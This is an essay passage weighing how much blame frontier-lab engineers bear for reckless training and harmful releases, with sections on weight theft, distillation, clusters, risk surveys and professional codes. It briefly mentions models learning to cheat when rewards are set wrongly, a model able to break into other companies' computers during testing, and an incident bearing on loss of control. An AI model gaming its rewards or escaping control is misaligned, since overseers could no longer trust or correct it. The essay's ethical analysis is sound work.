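
or less than two hours. Suppose 10,000 people had a copy and a court somehow persuaded 99.9% of them to delete it. Ten copies would be left, and any of their owners could put the model online again. People also rename and retrain models, so an investigator would not always recognise a copy.

Running a copy is also much cheaper than training the original. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 chips, but the finished weights fit in the memory of 11 of them, and running the model takes only a few more. A thief therefore avoids nearly all the cost of training.

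A lab can lose control of weights after sharing them with only a few people. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to remove them, but it could not get back the copies people had already made.

The permanence of published weights also protects people who put them to good use. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* argues that organisations need capable models to defend themselves against AI agents, and that open ones are cheaper and let a company keep sensitive material on its own machines. No government order could have switched off the open model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. On Lepora and Goodin's theory, irreversibility adds to blame only so far as it locks in steps towards a wrong, so locking in a benefit adds none.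 Anyone justifying publication has to weigh those steps against the benefits.

Executives usually decide whether to publish a model's weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended open release when the company published Llama 3 405B in 2024. Engineers who keep training jobs running at such a lab don't make that choice, but they should expect it. If the lab has announced in advance that it will publish a model, they know before the run starts that the weights will almost certainly become permanent.

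Responsibility for theft is more evenly spread. Leaders decide how much to spend on security and how far it may slow the work. Security engineers design the protections, but cluster and training-systems engineers must build them into the systems they run, which may mean storing fewer copies, giving fewer people access and accepting slower file transfers. An engineer who leaves an unprotected copy of the weights on a shared server to save an afternoon's work makes theft easier and bears some of the blame if it happens.

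RAND warned in a 2024 report on protecting model weights that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would require large investments starting immediately. AI has advanced quickly since then, and in November 2026 Anthropic still didn't think its security was good enough for its next generation of models.

### Removing dangerous abilities

Removing a model's dangerous abilities is an unreliable way to make it safe to publish, because anyone who has the weights can continue to train them. Training a model to refuse requests mostly affects when it uses an ability, and a modest amount of further training can undo the refusals. Researchers have also tried to make models forget whole subjects, but the knowledge often returns after a little retraining.

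Some of the strongest safeguards are outside the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Fable 5 is safer partly because Anthropic runs classifiers that check its inputs and outputs. A thief who copied the weights would not get the classifiers.

Leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data tends to last longer, because less of it is in the model to recover. Someone with the missing material and enough hardware can still teach it to the model. Filtering works better for specialised knowledge, such as how to grow a pathogen, than for hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Still, pretraining researchers choose the data, so they have some influence over how much harm stolen or published weights could do, even if they can't stop the theft or release.

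### Distillation

People can copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University used one of OpenAI's models to generate 52,000 examples, then trained the smallest LLaMA model on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than LLaMA and cost less than $600 to make. Stanford soon took down the public demo, but the examples and the code were already online.

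Distillation produces an incomplete copy. The student model learns mainly what the questions covered, and it needs to start from a good base model to get close to the frontier, so another lab's pretraining engineers have to contribute first. Distillation can still happen on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

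Switching off the original model prevents more copying but doesn't erase answers that someone has already saved. Public access therefore keeps leaking a little of the model's ability, even when the weights are secure. The executives who decide who gets access and the staff who look for suspicious accounts have the most direct control over this loss. Pretraining engineers create the ability that others want to copy, but they don't control who can query the model.

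A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post about Anthropic's delay thought that American labs had recently made distillation much harder, and that Chinese companies were falling behind as a result. If so, rivals have more reason to steal the weights, which makes weight security more important.

### Clusters

Clusters wear out, but the models trained on them go out of date sooner. Epoch AI measured the time between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest of its time. For five chip designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. The actual period of use for frontier training is slightly shorter, because labs usually finish training a model before they publish it.

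Chips can keep working for longer than that. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites a study of Titan, an American supercomputer, where more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled section had survived after three years. It also notes that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which date from 2020. As Goedecke warns, executives' statements deserve some caution, and newer chips use more power and may be less reliable.

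Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that chips lose their economic value much sooner. H100 rental prices fell from a peak of more than $8 an hour to about $2.10 in December 2025, barely enough to cover running costs. If electricity is scarce, a data centre may earn more by replacing working chips with new, more efficient ones.

That is bad news for the chips' owners, but it makes older training runs cheaper to repeat. Meta's run for Llama 3 405B used up to 16,384 H100s for 72 days, or about 28 million chip-hours. Renting that much time would cost roughly

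28 million × $8 = $224 million

at the peak price, and

28 million × $2.10 ≈ $59 million

at the later one. Engineers who build new clusters therefore help to make yesterday's frontier affordable to more people, including some whom no lab would have chosen as customers.

The site lasts longer than the chips. Goedecke estimates that land, power, cooling and similar costs make up 30 to 50% of spending on a data centre. For a $20 billion cluster, that is $6 billion to $10 billion worth of infrastructure that could still be useful once the chips are obsolete. Refitting the site would cost $10 billion to $14 billion at the same prices, and the owner would not have to wait for a new power connection.

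Contracts add pressure to keep using a cluster. Epoch AI cites an industry estimate that a typical deal to rent computing power lasts five years. A lab that has signed one must generally pay whether or not it starts another training run, so leaving the chips idle looks wasteful. But the contract doesn't oblige the lab to train anything dangerous. The lab could use the chips to serve customers or study safety, or let another company use them. SpaceX, for example, besides its deal with Anthropic, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026, and a smaller amount of capacity to Reflection AI.

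A cluster is also far easier to stop than a set of published weights. It stands in one place, draws hundreds of megawatts and is visible in satellite images. Its owner can shut it down, and a government can find it, inspect it or cut off its power. A cluster engineer's work lasts a long time and makes many later training runs cheaper, but other people have good opportunities to prevent each run, so the work's effects are much easier to prevent than the cluster's size and cost suggest.

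### Know-how

Engineers can't forget on demand how to train a model. Some of this knowledge is in published papers, such as Meta's detailed account of Llama 3, which are as hard to withdraw as published weights. Engineers take the rest with them when they change jobs, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

Know-how can also be stolen. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. Cluster and training-systems engineers produce this kind of knowledge. A competitor could use it to train many models, while stolen weights would give it only one.

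Even so, knowledge can be lost. In a 1995 study of nuclear weapons, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designers depend heavily on tacit knowledge, judgment acquired through practice that can't be fully written down. They suggested that if everyone stopped designing weapons for long enough, this knowledge would disappear with the people who had it, partly "uninventing" the bomb. Anthropic's remark to applicants that their expertise won't transfer easily suggests that large training runs also depend on tacit knowledge.

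AI weakens the hope that engineers' knowledge would disappear during a long pause. Labs now write much of their experience into software, and their agents can read old code, trace faults and propose improvements. If agents can do the work without the people who first learned it, the knowledge would survive the pause unless the labs also deleted the agents.

Individual engineers have more control over know-how than over weights. They usually can't decide to publish a model, but they can choose where to work next, whom to train and, within their employer's rules, what to put in a paper. An engineer who moves to a less careful lab brings know-how that nobody can later take away, which can do harm. Know-how that can't be taken back can also help, as when an engineer teaches a security team how to spot a stolen checkpoint.

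### Who makes the loss permanent?

Engineers who train a model create weights that can spread beyond recall, but other people usually decide whether they do. Suppose a lab keeps a model's weights private, with a 10% chance that someone eventually steals them. If its executives then decide to publish the weights, the chance that they spread beyond recall rises to 100%, so the decision adds 90 percentage points to the 10 that training created. If the executives also refused to pay for better security, they are responsible for much of the 10% too.

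Critics can point out that nobody can publish or steal weights that don't exist. Training is therefore necessary for any loss, which is why pretraining scores so highly on essentiality. But this doesn't show that training was the irreversible step, because the lab could still delete the weights after the run, and deletion would stop being effective only once they had been published. The chips and electricity were also necessary, and nobody thinks the power company made the loss permanent. Raising the engineers' irreversibility score merely because the weights had to exist would count essentiality twice.

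The reply is stronger when the engineers could have foreseen the loss. A biologist who creates a dangerous virus in a building where the freezers don't lock risks having it stolen. The managers should have bought locks, but the biologist should have waited for them. Similarly, training a model that a lab can't protect may be reckless even if its staff intend to keep the weights private. If so, the engineers who run the job are co-principals in wrong A, and the weak security is part of what makes the training reckless.

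Anthropic seems to accept this reasoning. It delayed pretraining its next model because it wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", according to a passage StanislavKrym quotes. Better protection for the weights was one of the two main purposes of the delay. Amodei could have let the run go ahead and improved security before release, but the weights could have been stolen before then. Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press reports that he also wants to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

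The delay protects only weights that Anthropic has yet to create. Its existing models are no safer unless the improved security also covers them, and its continuing research keeps adding to its know-how. The delay also doesn't settle how good the security has to be, since a lab that waits for perfect protection will never train anything. But an engineer can reasonably ask whether the storage is secure enough before helping to start a run, because later improvements can't protect weights that someone has already copied.

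## What do the engineers know, and how freely do they take part?

An engineer who asks whether a lab can protect a new model's weights needs a truthful answer and the freedom to refuse the work if the answer is no. Lepora and Goodin's test of responsibility also depends on knowledge and freedom, and people with a good excuse for lacking either are less to blame, however essential their work was.

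Engineers who keep a training run going know that their work contributes to a frontier model. Someone who installs chips may know less, since the site's owner can later rent it to a different lab. But for most of these engineers, the main uncertainty is whether frontier training is dangerous enough to be wrong.

### What insiders said in September 2026

When Coxon resigned, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed in his job, agreed within two hours. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.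 Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising very capable models, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which, if true, means that the people with the most power over training are the least able to claim they didn't know the risks.

Staff at other labs gave similar or higher figures. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

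Coxon thought that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well, but that many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" them. He had worked at both companies, though only briefly at Anthropic. Some people at OpenAI have clearly thought about the danger, including Williams and Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures. Ball wrote that a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). If Coxon is broadly right, Anthropic's engineers are less able to plead ignorance than OpenAI's, though they may have a better justification for their work if their lab is more careful.

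Most of those who spoke up work on safety, and many people choose that work because they are already worried. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Anna Wang, who has worked at both DeepMind and Anthropic, as saying the view is common among her peers, but nobody has published a survey of pretraining or cluster teams. Common Dreams reported that Hubinger also said "the risk from present models is low". A training-systems engineer could therefore accept everything he said and still think the current run is safe enough, though that defence gets weaker as models become more capable.

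VandeHei and Allen report that critics explain the warnings differently, saying the labs exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that he would gladly destroy the value of his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. The critics' explanation fits company announcements better than posts by staff under their own names, some of whom said their employer had no adequate plan. If the posts were insincere, their writers would be guilty of lying, but the posts would not be evidence that they knowingly gambled with lives.

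### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers in general are less alarmed. Researchers in a 2023 survey estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. A minority of very large figures raised the mean. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in the 2022 version, the typical answer rose from 5% to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have favoured an alarmist view. The survey's lead researcher defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

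In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers, more than three-quarters of them in universities or research organisations, and asked what one thing about AI worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Overall, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

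This is consistent with the median of 5%, since a researcher can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. But it suggests that Hubinger's outlook is unusual in the field as a whole.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent forecasts, from May and June 2026. Its panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put this at 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow. If progress is rapid, the figures were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Hubinger gives a worse disaster at least a 10% chance in a far shorter time, but even the panel's lower figures are high enough that an engineer should take the question seriously. More researchers may now want to act on it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and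 catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

Some eminent researchers think the danger is negligible. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate of the risk as below 0.01% and Bengio's as 20%. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, researchers who put the risk near zero don't expect the jump in ability that others fear.

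An engineer's beliefs also depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at frontier labs said they regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and that their leaders encouraged this. One lab researcher said academics feared losing funding if they talked about it, and a PhD student said raising it in academic circles could make someone look like a crank. Lab researchers thought they took the idea more seriously partly because they had watched progress from the inside, but they also said labs attract people who already believe in it. More sceptical participants pointed out that labs have a financial reason to exaggerate. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, but the interviews suggest that few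 researchers at frontier labs could claim never to have heard the subject discussed.

### Does sincere disbelief excuse?

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagines a shipowner who is about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. He has doubts about the ship, but talks himself out of them by recalling its many safe voyages and trusting in Providence. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford considers him guilty of the deaths, even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford adds that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived.

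If an engineer has studied the arguments and agrees with LeCun, but is wrong, she has made an honest mistake on a question that divides the experts and has not been reckless. An engineer resembles the shipowner if she feels uneasy whenever a colleague mentions the risk and responds by changing the subject.

Other people feel no unease because they never look. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor meant well, but he would have known better if he had read a recent issue of his medical journal, and he is at fault at least for not reading it.

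Gideon Rosen, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), makes this kind of blame much harder to establish. He argues that someone who acts in ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance came from an earlier act that they knew at the time was wrong. A doctor who forgot about the journal might then escape blame. For Lepora and Goodin, it is enough that the person could and should have found out. Their stricter standard seems better here, because Rosen's would excuse people for being thoughtless. The two standards differ less at a frontier lab, because colleagues and chief executives keep raising the subject there, and an engineer who knows nothing about it has probably chosen not to look.

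How much should an engineer find out? Suppose that 20 hours of reading and asking questions costs $10,000 of her time, and has a one-in-a-million chance of leading her to prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The expected benefit is

$100 billion / 1,000,000 = $100,000

or ten times the cost. Disasters of that size are not far-fetched. The median expert in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

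She should also check her beliefs again as the evidence changes. One PhD student told Field and colleagues in 2025 that language models probably could not produce groundbreaking ideas. A year later, OpenAI's researchers said that an agent had helped to produce key insights about pretraining. A reasonable person could still agree with the student, but only after looking at what the agent had done. Evidence that labs can lose control of their models has also become public. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), an international scientific panel published a brief in September 2026 on an incident behind many of the recent warnings. The panel concluded that stopping the incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems.

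Some engineers may accept the facts about the risk but see nothing wrong with taking it. Elizabeth Harman argues in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011) that a false moral belief does not excuse an act that shows too little concern for other people. Her view would condemn an engineer who thinks a 10% risk to everyone is acceptable because the work is interesting. It less clearly condemns someone who has weighed the same risk against millions of deaths from disease, as Bostrom does, because that person may be wrong about consent but is not indifferent to other people's lives.

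### The ACM and NSPE codes

Professional codes define more specifically what an engineer should find out. Under the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), last revised in 2018, computing professionals should thoroughly evaluate their systems' effects and possible risks, and take "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess those risks frequently as people use it, or not deploy it. Members should also report signs of risks that could cause harm. If their leaders do nothing, they may need to blow the whistle, but they should first assess the facts carefully, because misguided reports can also do harm.

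The code of America's National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules their judgment and this endangers life or property, they must tell their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority.

Few frontier engineers have formally promised to follow the ACM or NSPE code. The ACM's code applies to its members, and the NSPE's reflects the work of licensed engineers, who design things such as bridges and power plants. Software engineers usually need no licence. The codes are still useful as a public standard because they show what these professions considered reasonable to expect before anyone accused pretraining engineers of wrongdoing.

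The strictest rule in the ACM's code of ethics covers deployment, which suits an ordinary program better than a frontier model that can break into other companies' computers while it is still being tested. Engineers should therefore ask about risks before a training run starts. A training-systems engineer doesn't have to test the model for dangerous abilities herself, but she should know whether another team will, what result would stop the run, and who has the authority to stop it. If no one can tell her, that is a sign of risk, which she should report under the code.

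### What secrecy hides

During the Manhattan Project, young women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, watched dials and turned knobs to separate uranium for a bomb that nobody had told them about. They could not realistically have found out what the uranium was for, so their ignorance excused them.

Frontier labs also restrict information. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that Anthropic shares each of its main methods for getting more out of its computing power only with people who need to know it. This makes theft and leaks less likely, but it can leave an engineer knowing little about the rest of the project. She may watch the loss fall for months without learning what the model did in a safety test, and she can't tell from the loss alone whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

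The public may know even less. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to reserve for internal use more of the AI systems that are good at coding or research. An engineer who trains such a system is one of the few people who know it exists. Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, so their colleagues can hear fears that outsiders can't.

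Unlike the women at Oak Ridge, a frontier engineer knows what kind of thing she is building and that other teams have information about its dangers. A lab can tell her that a model failed a test without revealing how to build or misuse the model. If she asks and her managers mislead her, much of the blame shifts to them. If they refuse to answer, she still learns that her lab expects her to carry on without knowing the result.

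### How free are they to leave?

Frontier engineers face much weaker pressures than Reagle's bank teller at gunpoint. The most common pressure is money, and a large salary is an inducement rather than a threat. Taking a huge fee did not make Lepora and Goodin's doctor any less responsible.

Unvested shares, which employees lose if they leave too early, feel more like a threat. In 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose even shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the policy. Such a threat puts real pressure on people to keep quiet. But losing a fortune is easier to bear after several years of high pay, and Coxon gave up all his Anthropic shares.

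Visas can limit an engineer's freedom more than money does. An engineer on an H-1B, a common American work visa for specialists, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. If her partner has a job there and her children are in school, she has much more to lose than a colleague who is a citizen. The rule also makes it easier to change employer than to stop working, because she could move to a rival lab in that time but couldn't stay to spend a year campaigning.

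People also fear for their careers. At one point, nearly a quarter of the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* (267 of 1,134) were anonymous. Some of the anonymous signers may just like privacy, but others probably worried about how their employer would react, even though several of the labs' leaders had signed. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives special protection to whistleblowers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a training-systems engineer may not qualify.

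One way to make leaving easier is for engineers to leave together. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to walk out if an agreed condition is met. Signatories would get a warning when the condition was close, so that they could prepare. The proposal would begin with a survey, which could be useful even if nobody ever walked out. The paper also says that researchers at Chinese labs might be less able to join. An engineer who could lose far more than a job by refusing to take part has a much better excuse than an engineer in San Francisco.

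Rare skills weaken a plea of pressure. A specialist can usually find another employer, who will pay for a lawyer and a visa, and she may have enough savings to wait for the right job. An ordinary engineer or a chip technician may have neither. Suppose that pressure reduces the ordinary engineer's responsibility to 0.6 but the specialist's only to 0.9. With the earlier contributions of 0.10 and 0.25, and a wrong with a badness of 10, their scores are

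- ordinary engineer: 0.6 × 10 × 0.10 = 0.6
- specialist: 0.9 × 10 × 0.25 = 2.25

The specialist's score is now almost four times as high, up from two and a half times when both were fully responsible. Scarcity is rightly counted twice, since it makes her contribution larger, because the lab would struggle to replace her, and her responsibility greater, because she could easily find another job.

This works only if some of her offers are for other kinds of work. If every company that wants her trains frontier models, her skill lets her choose between labs, perhaps for a more careful one, but doesn't make it much easier to stop doing frontier work. A cluster engineer may be freer to leave than a pretraining researcher, since banks, universities and weather services also need people who can run large computers.

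### Who makes the plan, and who adjusts to it?

Lepora and Goodin think that planners bear more responsibility than people who only carry out a plan. At a frontier lab, executives and chief scientists decide how much to spend, when to start and what the model is for. Scaling researchers advise them, and their advice can settle much of the plan. Meta, for example, made Llama 3 almost exactly the size that its researchers' small experiments had suggested, so those researchers largely decided how big the model would be, though not whether Meta should have one.

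Pretraining researchers plan a different part, influencing which skills a model will have by choosing how much code and mathematics it is trained on. Training-systems and cluster engineers mostly plan the means, such as how to divide the model among chips or how to connect the chips. An engineer can do this skillfully without having any say in what the lab will train, so technical skill alone is not evidence of a planning role.

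These engineers score higher on responsiveness, which means adjusting to other people to make a shared plan succeed. Meta's 2022 paper on OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, gives an example. Training took about two months on 992 GPUs. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service for checks or repair. When the loss shot up instead of falling, the engineers on call found that they could often rescue the run by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights.

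When a training run fails, the engineer on call has to work out whether the problem is a chip, a bug or a bad batch of data, and then bring in whoever can fix it. Everyone involved adjusts what they are doing so that the run can continue, and no instructions could have covered all of this in advance. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), treats this kind of mutual responsiveness, along with a readiness to help one another, as a mark of people truly acting together. Two people who sing a duet but would not help each other through a missed note are not cooperating in this sense. Engineers who get up at night to save a run are clearly both responsive to one another and ready to help.

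Software has since taken over many of these repairs, as it did for Llama 3. But the engineers who write that software are still responding to failures, only in advance, just as someone who installs a sprinkler system is trying to stop fires even if she is asleep when one starts.

The engineers adjust their work to the lab's plan to train a model. If the training is reckless, this makes it hard for them to claim that they only followed orders. It doesn't add to their part in a customer's fraud, because they don't know the fraudster's plan and don't help it overcome obstacles.

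### Wanting safety while the firm wants to lead

If frontier training is reckless, the purpose an engineer may share is to build the most capable model first, despite the danger. Hardly anyone at a frontier lab wants a catastrophe, but sharing a reckless purpose doesn't require wanting the harm, because reckless people usually have an innocent goal. For example, a driver with bad brakes wants to arrive on time, and a passenger who urges him to go faster shares that purpose without wanting a crash.

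Many engineers would say that they want safe AI, which is a different aim from their company's. At Anthropic the two aims are hard to separate. According to Coxon, staff there believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology first. An engineer who accepts this wants the company to lead, even if only as a means to safety, so she shares part of its purpose but not its wish to make money. Nolan notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at the time, and Marks gave commercial pressure as one reason companies keep building.

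By Reagle's equation, an engineer who would score 2 for her contribution alone would score only 2.5 if she also shared half of the company's purpose. Good intentions therefore remove only a small part of the blame for doing the work, though they may matter more in justifying it.

Engineers' motives are also hard to verify while safety and speed require the same work. They become clearer when the two conflict. Anthropic has said that it will "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). An engineer who argues for stopping a run after a worrying test, knowing that a rival may overtake the lab, gives good evidence that she cares more about safety than about leading. One who says she is there for safety, but has never wanted the lab to slow down, may be sincere, but she would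 have done the same work so far if she only wanted the lab to win.

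## Are they more to blame than people in other jobs at the same lab?

An engineer accused of recklessness can usually name a colleague who seems more to blame, such as the executive who ordered the training run or the evaluator who approved the finished model. Whether the engineer is right depends largely on which wrong the critics mean, because people in different jobs are more closely involved in different wrongs.

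Executives' responsibility is the easiest to assess because they decide whether to train a model, how much to spend on precautions and whether to release the result. These decisions make them central to both wrong A (reckless training) and wrong B (harmful release or use). They can also demand information from every team, so ignorance is a poor excuse for them.

Post-training researchers work on the model after pretraining, which puts them a step closer to any customer who misuses it. They can teach a model to cheat by rewarding the wrong things, as the incidents in the summer of 2026 suggested. But they also do most of the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. If a version turns out badly, the lab can go back to the base model and try again.

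Release evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities and report to the people who decide whether to release it. This work reduces the risk when it is done well. Evaluators contribute to a wrong if they test carelessly, play down what they find or approve a model they should have opposed. An evaluator who gives a clear warning that the executives ignore bears little blame.

Product staff turn the model into something people will pay for. Their work is close to the model's misuse and far from its training, though the revenue helps pay for the next cluster.

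A policy employee who persuades legislators to drop a good safety law makes it easier for every lab to be reckless, which could do more harm than anything a single engineer does. Helping to pass the law could do good on the same scale.

### A worked score

We can compare a pretraining specialist with an evaluator who approves a dangerous model too easily by scoring each person's contribution as the unweighted average of centrality, proximity and irreversibility. This rough score shows how much the comparison depends on which wrong we consider.

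| Wrong and job | Centrality (assumed) | Proximity (assumed) | Irreversibility (assumed) | Contribution (average of the assumed numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pretraining specialist | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| A: release evaluator | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| B: pretraining specialist | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| B: release evaluator | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.62 |

The figure for the specialist's centrality comes from the earlier example. Under wrong A, she works directly on the training run or is one decision away from it, and the weights she produces can be hard to contain. The evaluator contributes to the same wrong by passing the previous model, which reassures the executives as they approve the next run. They would probably have approved it anyway, so his numbers are low.

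Under wrong B, the evaluator's approval comes just before the release, and people may do things with a released model that nobody can reverse. The specialist's work is several decisions further back. She therefore contributes about twice as much as he does to wrong A, and less than half as much to wrong B.

Weighting the three measures differently would change the size of the gap but would not reverse either result, because in each case one person scores at least as high as the other on every measure. Under wrong B, the evaluator's score is 2.7 times the specialist's if only proximity counts, but the two scores are equal if only centrality counts. So saying that one person is "twice as much" to blame means very little, even when it is clear who is more to blame.

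Mistakes in the assumed numbers could reverse the order. Suppose that under wrong A each of the specialist's numbers is 0.15 too high and each of the evaluator's is 0.15 too low. The corrected averages are

- specialist: (0.10 + 0.75 + 0.35) / 3 = 0.40
- evaluator: (0.25 + 0.65 + 0.35) / 3 ≈ 0.42

Nobody can estimate these quantities to within 0.15. Six errors would rarely all favour the same person by chance, but they easily could if one of the two people filled in the table.

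The scores also leave out responsibility. If responsibility comes in degrees, and the specialist was only half responsible under wrong A, her score becomes 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.28, which is almost the same as the evaluator's 0.27. She might be only half responsible because the lab had assured her its tests were thorough. If the evaluator misled her, some of the blame she loses should go to him.

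Ranking the specialist and the evaluator overall requires deciding how bad each wrong is. Under Reagle's equation, with both people fully responsible and neither sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, the specialist's total is 0.55 times the badness of A plus 0.28 times the badness of B. The evaluator's is 0.27 times the badness of A plus 0.62 times the badness of B. The totals are equal when A is about 1.2 times as bad as B. A critic who thinks frontier training gambles with everyone's life will put the specialist first, while one who sees nothing wrong with training but worries about fraud will put the evaluator first. Adding the two wrongs is fair only if they are separate. If the danger of fraud is part of what made the training reckless, the sum counts that danger twice.

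An average designed for helpers will also understate the responsibility of engineers who run a reckless training job, because they are co-principals rather than helpers. It may also understate the responsibility of some evaluators, since their tests are among the precautions that keep training from being reckless.

If these scores are roughly right, they can support a limited claim, such as that a specialist contributes more than an evaluator to reckless training, but they cannot show that pretraining engineers are generally more to blame than evaluators.

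### 80,000 Hours' advice

80,000 Hours' careers review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) is the closest thing to a published ranking. It covers which jobs do good or harm, not who deserves blame, but someone who takes a job knowing that it is probably harmful needs a better reason than someone who takes a harmless one.

80,000 Hours thinks that scaling up models probably speeds up the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, more than any other work. It expects post-training work, such as fine-tuning a model or building applications on it, to speed this up less. It advises people to avoid jobs in scaling, model architecture, optimizers and hardware unless they trust a company's leaders enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good". It gives the same advice about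 product, sales, communications and human resources, because success in those jobs helps the company move faster. It favours safety research, governance and information security, and guesses that securing powerful models is worthwhile even at an irresponsible company.

In the original version of the review, 80,000 Hours warned more specifically against making the training of very large models more efficient, including through better optimizers and reduced-precision training (doing the calculations with shorter numbers to save time). That covers much of what training-systems engineers do. 80,000 Hours also said in that version that many jobs advancing AI capabilities, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and could even be beneficial.

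The expert evidence behind this advice is thin. For its first survey, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and they disagreed. 80,000 Hours had chosen people who it thought were well informed and who it knew held a range of views, so the replies offer useful arguments but can't show what most experts think. The updated review also drew on two follow-up surveys but gives no figures for them.

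One of the anonymous replies tried to estimate how little a single researcher matters. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would increase the field by 1/6,000. But most of those authors never worked on a frontier training run. One more person in Nick Joseph's group at Anthropic would have increased the group by about 1/40, 150 times as much. The reply's author accepted that the argument did not apply to big actors such as major labs. 80,000 Hours thinks such arguments have some merit but is wary of them, because people can use them to justify unethical actions.

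Part of the ranking is also out of date. 80,000 Hours judged post-training less harshly before OpenAI's reasoning models showed how much reinforcement learning could add. Pretraining has sped up since, so the concern about scaling still holds, but post-training researchers can no longer assume that their work speeds up AI much less than pretraining does.

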